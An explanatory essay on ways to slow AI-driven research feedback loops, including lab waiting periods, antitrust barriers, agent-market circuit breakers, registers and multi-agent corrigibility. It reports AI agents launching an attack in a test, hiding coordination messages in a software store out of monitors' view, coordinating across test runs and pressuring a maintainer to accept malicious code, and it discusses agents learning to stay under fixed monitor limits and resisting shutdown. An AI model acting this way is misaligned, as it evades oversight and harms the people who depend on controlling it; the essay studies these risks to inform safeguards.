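If each model takes 90 days to help produce the next, a 14-day wait stretches the cycle to 104 days and slows improvement by about 13%. If the cycle shrank to 14 days, the same wait would halve the speed. However short the cycle became, there could be no more than 26 new models a year. A fixed wait therefore has little effect at first and a larger one as the process accelerates, which is sensible for a measure meant to slow it down.

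The waiting period is a weak restraint for now, because Anthropic's older models can continue the research during it and no other company has to observe one. It limits how often improvements come, but a single improvement could still be very large. Amodei describes the rule as an experiment and says the period may get longer.

### Models that never leave the building

A model can still do research inside a company after its public release is cancelled, so cancelling a release slows AI research less than it might appear. OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra but kept developing more capable models. Of the steps in the table, only the pauses in training directly delayed the next generation of models.

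Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reports that by November many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had struggled to contain or control them in tests. Some staff thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. They were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

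Keeping a model internal protects the public from some kinds of misuse and stops rivals from training on its answers. But the July attack came from an internal test, and most of the agents involved ran a model that OpenAI had never released. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Keeping the leading models internal would also hide them from outside researchers and competitors. Competitors would have to guess how far behind they were, and a laboratory that overestimates a rival's lead has as much reason to hurry as one that is actually behind.

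### When slowing down together may be illegal

A company can pause alone without antitrust risk, but a long pause would cost it less if its competitors paused too. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain competition, and competitors who agree to hold back their products give customers less choice, whatever their motives. The law could therefore apply to laboratories that agree to be careful, even though it doesn't apply to pricing programs that keep prices high without an agreement.

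Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said safety work did not need to wait for one. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement, as the Associated Press reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

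On the public record, the claim looks weak. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had responded favourably to Amodei's essay, but publicly agreeing with a competitor is not a deal. OpenAI had paused in the summer, before the essay came out, and Anthropic had declined to do the same. But even a weak case costs money to defend, and companies that have just faced one may be reluctant to discuss timetables.

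Amodei and Altman seem to disagree less than their remarks suggest. Companies can publish safety methods, admit evaluators and write common testing standards without agreeing to build less. OpenAI says it will work with other laboratories on voluntary standards "with or without government support". An agreement on when to train the next model, or how fast to improve it, is much closer to what antitrust law forbids. Amodei probably means agreements of this kind when he calls some forms of coordination "legally challenging".

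In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, put the question to antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, who could tell companies which discussions the government doesn't intend to challenge. Guidance would not stop customers from suing, though, and customers brought the September case. An exemption passed by Congress could stop them, but a loosely written one might also protect deals that have little to do with safety.

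The US government's position is mixed. A White House accord has encouraged companies to admit embedded evaluators, and the United States and China have agreed on a hotline for reporting incidents. But President Trump said in September that the country would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there. Official support for a joint slowdown therefore seems unlikely soon.

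Amodei also describes a way for restraint to spread without an agreement. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such messages. In principle, this is a feedback loop that nobody controls and that makes the industry safer. It probably works best for practices that recruits like and that require little sacrifice, such as publishing safety research. Other companies may be less likely to copy one that gives up six weeks in a close race. Amodei concedes that the method works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

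### Two laboratories find weaknesses in internet cryptography

On 5 December, in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the two companies announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers.

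Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and that it concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

If two laboratories found such weaknesses at about the same time, others may be close behind. Suppose that each of six laboratories has a 20% chance of finding a given weakness within a year. The chance that none of them finds it is 0.8⁶, or 26%. If one laboratory decides not to look, that chance rises only to 0.8⁵, or 33%. If each laboratory instead had a 50% chance of finding the weakness, the chance that none finds it would rise from under 2% to about 3% when one decides not to look.

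These figures treat the laboratories' chances as independent, which they probably aren't. Laboratories that use similar models and methods will tend to succeed or fail together, so two successes suggest that the others' chances are higher than they seemed beforehand. But the companies have not said when each made its discovery or whether they found the same weaknesses, and a joint announcement doesn't show that the discoveries were made close together.

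The companies' decision to withhold their methods makes more sense than deciding not to look. Few organisations have models that could make such a discovery, but many criminals could use a published method. Secrecy also gives everyone else time to replace the weak algorithms. It works best when both companies keep quiet, because one publication would end it. They managed to coordinate, with the government involved, but neither had much to gain by publishing first, and it would be harder for them to agree to delay a profitable model.

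The National Security Agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies' joint statement didn't announce a pause, but they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

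The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). She argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If the Americans stopped looking, they might only be the last to learn which systems were unsafe. Two laboratories found weaknesses separately, which strengthens her argument, at least for cryptography, where finding a weakness is the first step towards replacing the affected system.

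The argument carries over less easily to building more capable AI. A better model can also help defenders, but a laboratory that loses control of one has no ready-made replacement, whereas cryptography has a replacement that people need to adopt quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their own switch up to the first half of 2027. Many other organisations will probably take longer, and a secret that two laboratories found separately may not stay secret until they finish.

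## Proposals for brakes on populations of AI agents

When a laboratory pauses, only its own agents stop. Several groups of researchers have proposed brakes that would act on many owners' agents at once, as a trading halt acts on a whole market. Bariach and Law (2026) argue in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* that building well-behaved models one at a time isn't enough, because safety will also depend on the world the agents share. Few of the proposed brakes exist yet, and AI research may be the hardest field in which to use one.

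### A general intelligence made of parts

The fullest proposal is *Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do any task people routinely do. Most safety work assumes that one company will build AGI as a single system and can test it before release. Tomašev and colleagues hypothesize that it may instead appear first as a "patchwork", a network of narrower agents that can do together what none can do alone.

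In one example, an agent accepts the job of writing a financial report and delegates the parts. A second agent searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse them. The first agent then combines the results. A network of thousands of specialists that can find and hire each other could do far more kinds of work than any one of them.

Cost is the main reason to expect a network of specialised agents. The best models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper, specialised ones. The network will stay sparse if agents remain hard to connect, but common standards could let it grow faster than anyone builds safeguards for it. It could also improve suddenly, because a new program that assigns tasks better would improve the whole network without improving any of the agents in it.

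The hypothesis is plausible but less compelling than it was in December 2025. Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models could then complete only software tasks of less than three hours. Leading models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so a patchwork of them would add less. But the case for the proposed brakes doesn't depend on the hypothesis, because the Flash Crash involved programs that were far from generally intelligent.

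### Brakes for a market of agents

Tomašev and colleagues imagine agents trading services in a controlled market, connected to the internet and the real economy only through monitored gateways. To join, each agent would need an unforgeable digital identity tied to a verified legal owner, and any agent it created would also be tied to an owner. A regulator could use these identities to find an agent's owner, though they wouldn't stop a feedback loop. They would also make it harder for one owner to pose as many people. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, cite security researchers who found only about 17,000 people behind the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

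The market would also have circuit breakers. Automatic monitors would watch for a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of resources, or agents creating new tools unusually fast. The response would escalate in steps from higher fees or lower request limits for the fastest agents to a pause on all non-essential activity. Full operation would resume once investigators had identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

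A small charge on every interaction would discourage agents from flooding shared systems. In Anthropic's experiment with a crowded queue, agents asked for a place 30 times a second, which would cost $108 an hour at a tenth of a cent per request. But to stop a feedback loop with a gain of *g*, a charge has to deter more than 1 − 1/*g* of the responses, which is a sixth at a gain of 1.2 and two-thirds at a gain of 3. A small charge would not have deterred the funds that had to sell in August 2007.

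Tomašev and colleagues propose automatic limits on groups of agents that grow quickly. An agent that creates new agents very fast, takes over much of the computing power or suddenly does much better on standard tests would go into quarantine with a strict resource quota. In an emergency, the market's operator could switch off tools that let agents modify themselves.

Monitors would also look for new abilities in the network as a whole. They would map which agents work together, search for stable, closely connected groups, and track whether those groups solve problems that no member can solve alone. Researchers still lack the tools to predict, measure and monitor such changes, according to Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026).

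Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that agents can learn a fixed limit and stay just below it, so they want some triggers to be secret and to change over time. A bigger weakness is that the proposal assumes a controlled market, while agents already deal with each other on the open internet. Even in a closed environment, agents may find a channel that the monitors don't cover. The OpenAI agents behind the July attack left messages in a store meant for software, so a map of their official connections would have shown agents working alone.

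### Registers and licences

Chiodo and Müller propose that operators of the largest and riskiest systems list them in a register, describing how each one behaves and who controls it. Developers would need a licence, which they could lose if their work caused harm. Some systems would also have to slow down or shut off automatically if they suddenly became much faster or larger than usual. These measures don't need a purpose-built market.

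They treat a pair of interacting systems as safe if either one has an effective safeguard. If a share *p* of systems has one, the share of pairs still at risk is (1 − *p*)². Safeguards on 70% of systems would therefore protect 91% of pairs.

This works for two programs that respond to each other, like the Amazon booksellers', but it overestimates how much partial safeguards help in a crowd. There, the gain is roughly proportional to the number of agents that respond, so safeguards on 70% of them reduce it by 70%. A gain of 5 would fall to 1.5, which is still above 1, so the loop would keep growing among the agents without safeguards.

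A register also has to record the right information. In August 2007, a description of each fund's program would have helped little without a list of the shares the fund held. Licensing individual programmers makes less sense now that agents write most of the code at some companies, but a regulator could still license companies and revoke those licences.

### How far an owner's authority reaches

Reid and colleagues, writing for the Australian government, sort deployments by how much governance the interacting agents share. In the simplest case, one organisation runs all the agents and can stop them all. In shared environments, several organisations use one platform and accept its rules, as traders do on an exchange. In open environments, agents interact with unfamiliar agents on public infrastructure, and nobody has authority over all of them.

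Automated research sits at both ends of this scale, because one company has full authority inside a laboratory but no central exchange could call a halt across laboratories. Reid and colleagues explain that a halt in an open environment would require many platforms to stop together and coordinate the reversal of harmful changes. Their operators have no forum in which to agree on this, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have after interrupting other people's business.

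Until such a forum exists, they advise organisations to treat unfamiliar agents as potentially hostile and to set hard limits on how fast their own agents can act and how much they can spend. The companies they consulted rarely connected agents on purpose, which may leave time to build shared safeguards while that is still easy. But public infrastructure is changing quickly. Reid and colleagues cite UK AI Security Institute figures on servers that supply agents with tools, where signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

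### Warning levels

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapt a method that intelligence agencies used in the Cold War to spot preparations for an attack. Writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, they list seven indicators:

- scheming;
- manipulation;
- deception;
- self-preservation;
- unauthorised acquisition of resources;
- pursuit of a goal that matched the intended one only in training;
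- gradual drift in behaviour.

Their warning levels run from 0, where nobody has observed any of the indicators, to 5, where control has failed and the harm is widespread. At level 1, the indicators appear only in research and tests. The criteria for level 4 include three or more indicators in a single case, deliberate concealment and measurable harm.

The scheme suits systems that misbehave. The July attack, for example, met several of the level 4 criteria, although it began in the kind of test that level 1 describes. The scheme is much less suited to a drift in which every program does what its owner wants, because such a drift need not show any of the seven indicators. A crash like that of August 2007 could happen at level 0. Even the warning about self-improvement covers a system that modifies itself, rather than many laboratories that build on each other's work. Indicators for a population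 would need to cover other things, such as how many agents run the same model and how quickly one agent's output becomes another's input.

### Five places to intervene

| Who could act | What they could measure | Coupling they could weaken | How it could fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute providers | Each customer's use of chips, and how fast it grows | Success that pays for more chips | Laboratories use their own chips, or customers divide work among providers |
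| Model developers | How many copies work together, and through which channels | Behaviour that copies of a model share | Each developer sees only its own agents, and nobody can recall open models |
| Hosts of shared code and models | Who uploads what, and how quickly others adopt it | Reuse of other agents' work | Copies remain in use, or agents move to another site |
| Funders and publishers | Whether independent groups can repeat a result | Published methods | Companies need neither grants nor journals |
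| Regulators | Incidents and the pace of research across companies | Competition that makes every company hurry | Work moves abroad, or companies influence the rules |

Compute providers could slow a loop that Reid and colleagues describe, in which capable agents earn money, buy more computing power and become more capable. A provider can count a customer's chips more easily than it can tell what they are used for, so it may be unable to distinguish a research project from a popular product.

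Model developers can best detect correlated behaviour, because they can compare thousands of copies of the same model. They could give an update to a few agents first, so that a new fault doesn't reach all of them at once. They also decide what to reward. Anderson warns that if research agents can see each other's code and developers reward whichever contributes most, the agents may learn to disguise their contributions. Anderson also found that the safety reports companies publish with new models contain hardly any tests of agents in groups.

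The most practical brake may be for hosts of shared code to delay uploads. Suppose agents build on each other's uploads once a day, and the host starts holding every upload for a week of checks. Each round would then take eight days. At a gain of 1.1, activity would take about 13 months to grow a hundredfold, instead of seven weeks. The delay would give people time to find out what is growing, although it wouldn't reduce the gain.

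Such hosts already have reason to watch agents. In August, as Anderson recounts, the UK AI Security Institute reported that copies of Claude Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs. The model had also pressed the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. A host can remove a bad upload but can't remove the copies that others have already downloaded.

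Funders and publishers could require independent replication before they fund follow-up work or publish a method. This would mostly slow universities and open projects, which are best placed to check the companies' claims. Funders can probably do more by paying for the missing tools. In June 2026, Google DeepMind and several partners offered up to $10 million for research on groups of agents, including ways to monitor them and reduce collective harm.

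Only regulators can bind every company in a country, including those that would lose by stopping. They could also give operators legal protection for halting together. But regulators would depend on the other four groups for most of their information.

A few of these measures exist. Since January 2026, Mastercard has let customers of two Australian banks authorise an agent to make purchases, and the shop and the banks can see that an agent made them. Outside payments, there are technical standards for agents' identities but no widely trusted body to issue those identities. Chiodo and Müller think the EU's AI Act could support a register, though the Act's main duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. A bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025 lists loss of control among the incidents that the Department of Energy may need to evaluate. Markets have compulsory brakes and some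 AI laboratories have paused voluntarily, but nobody has built a way to halt agents across platforms.

### A circuit breaker for automated research

Suppose the leading laboratories and a regulator agreed to try a brake on AI research agents. Every month, each laboratory would run its newest models on the same secret tests and report how much computing power its research agents had used. If AI was improving more than 2.5 times as fast as in a reference period, every laboratory would stop its agents from running training experiments for two weeks while investigators looked for the cause. Customers could keep using existing models.

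The trigger is the difficult part, because research progress is much harder to measure than a share price, which an exchange can read every second. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, and the 95% confidence interval for its estimate still ran from 1.5 to 2.8. If monthly readings were equally uncertain and the true figure was 2, each reading would have about an 8% chance of tripping the breaker by mistake. Assuming independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be more than 60%. If the true figure was 3, which should trip the breaker, a reading would fail to trip it about one time in eight.

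Computing power is easier to count, but a fixed limit on it would restrict research less as software became more efficient. If software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, the same chips support about six times as much research after a year. To hold the amount of research steady, the regulator would have to cut the limit by 84% a year, which few companies would accept.

Someone also has to decide whose activity counts toward the limit. If the limit applies to each laboratory separately, total research can keep growing as more laboratories join. If it applies to all of them together, one company's breakthrough halts its rivals' research, which gives them a strong reason to dispute the measurement. Companies that expected a halt could also rush their largest experiments, as traders may rush to sell before a trading halt.

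A narrower trigger, such as OpenAI's planned rule on unauthorised coordination between agents, would be easier to observe. It might have stopped the July runs before the attack, but it would miss research that speeds up while every agent follows its instructions.

### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

A halt also works better if agents stop when people tell them to. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. The standard explanation of why an agent might allow this is Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' off-switch game (2017). *The Oversight Game* (2025) explains that the agent in that game permits intervention only if it is unsure what it should be trying to achieve and treats the person's decision as evidence about that.

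Suppose an agent has a plan with a 60% chance of gaining its owner $10 and a 40% chance of losing them $10, and only the owner can tell which will happen. If the agent acts at once, the plan is worth 0.6 × $10 − 0.4 × $10 = $2 on average. If the agent waits for approval, the owner blocks the plan when it is bad, so waiting raises the average to 0.6 × $10 = $6.

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) showed that agents who are each corrigible alone can become incorrigible together once their choices affect one another.

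A race is one way this could happen. Suppose several such agents, each with a different owner, compete for a single opportunity that goes to whichever acts first. If they all wait, or all act at once, each has an equal chance of getting it. The table gives each agent's average gain.

| Competing agents | All wait for approval | One acts while the others wait | All act at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
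| 1 | $6 | $2 | $2 |
| 2 | $3 | $2 for the one that acts | $1 |
| 4 | $1.50 | $2 for the one that acts | $0.50 |

With two agents, each does better by waiting if it expects the other to wait, but with four, each does better by acting at once, whatever the others do. All four therefore act, and each earns a third of what it would have if all had waited. In 40% of cases, one of them carries out a plan that its owner would have blocked. Each agent would have waited for approval if tested alone. In this example, a rule that makes all of them wait solves the problem, because no agent can gain by going first.

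*The Oversight Game* cites work by Garber and colleagues (2025) in which even a single agent may resist shutdown, despite sharing a person's aims, because it knows something the person doesn't.

Agrawal and colleagues showed that a group can resist correction, but not how often real groups will. A company can usually stop its own agents by shutting down the computers they run on, even if the agents aren't corrigible. Stopping agents is much harder when they belong to many owners and nobody has access to all the computers.

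### Who escapes the brake, and who holds it

People who don't join a scheme can keep running agents without its brakes, and may even do better than those who join. Tomašev and colleagues warn that safety checks can make agents slower and more expensive, so customers may prefer agents without them. They suggest safety certificates that would let certified agents charge more. This might work when a failure would harm the customer, but is less likely to work when it would harm others.

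Research could also move to a country without a brake, or continue on open models. Those models have recently lagged the leaders by about four months, so if the leaders halted, outsiders who kept up their pace would match them in about that time. Outsiders might take longer, since they learn partly from what the leaders release. Even a partial brake could therefore gain a few months, but probably not the year or two that Amodei wants.

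Whoever can halt everyone's agents also has great power. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that powerful people, or the agents themselves, might capture the central infrastructure and disable it or use it as a weapon. For example, the operator of a directory that admits agents could exclude a competitor's agents. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. Baronchelli would rather divide the powers among institutions, as markets do. For a research breaker, one body could measure progress, another could order the halt, and a court could overturn it.

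Secret triggers are hard to combine with divided powers. Secrecy makes a limit harder to evade, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the operator applies the limit fairly. The operator could publish each trigger after replacing it, but by then a company might have lost weeks of work to an unfair halt.

A halt stops useful work too. During a wave of cyberattacks, for example, it might stop agents that were repairing software flaws as well as those exploiting them. Someone would have to decide in advance which work is essential, and every company would have reason to argue that its own work is.

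A mistaken trading halt lasts 15 minutes, but with readings as uncertain as METR's, the research breaker could needlessly make every laboratory lose two weeks in most years. Companies would then press for a higher limit that was rarely reached, much as US exchanges raised theirs after the halts of 1997.
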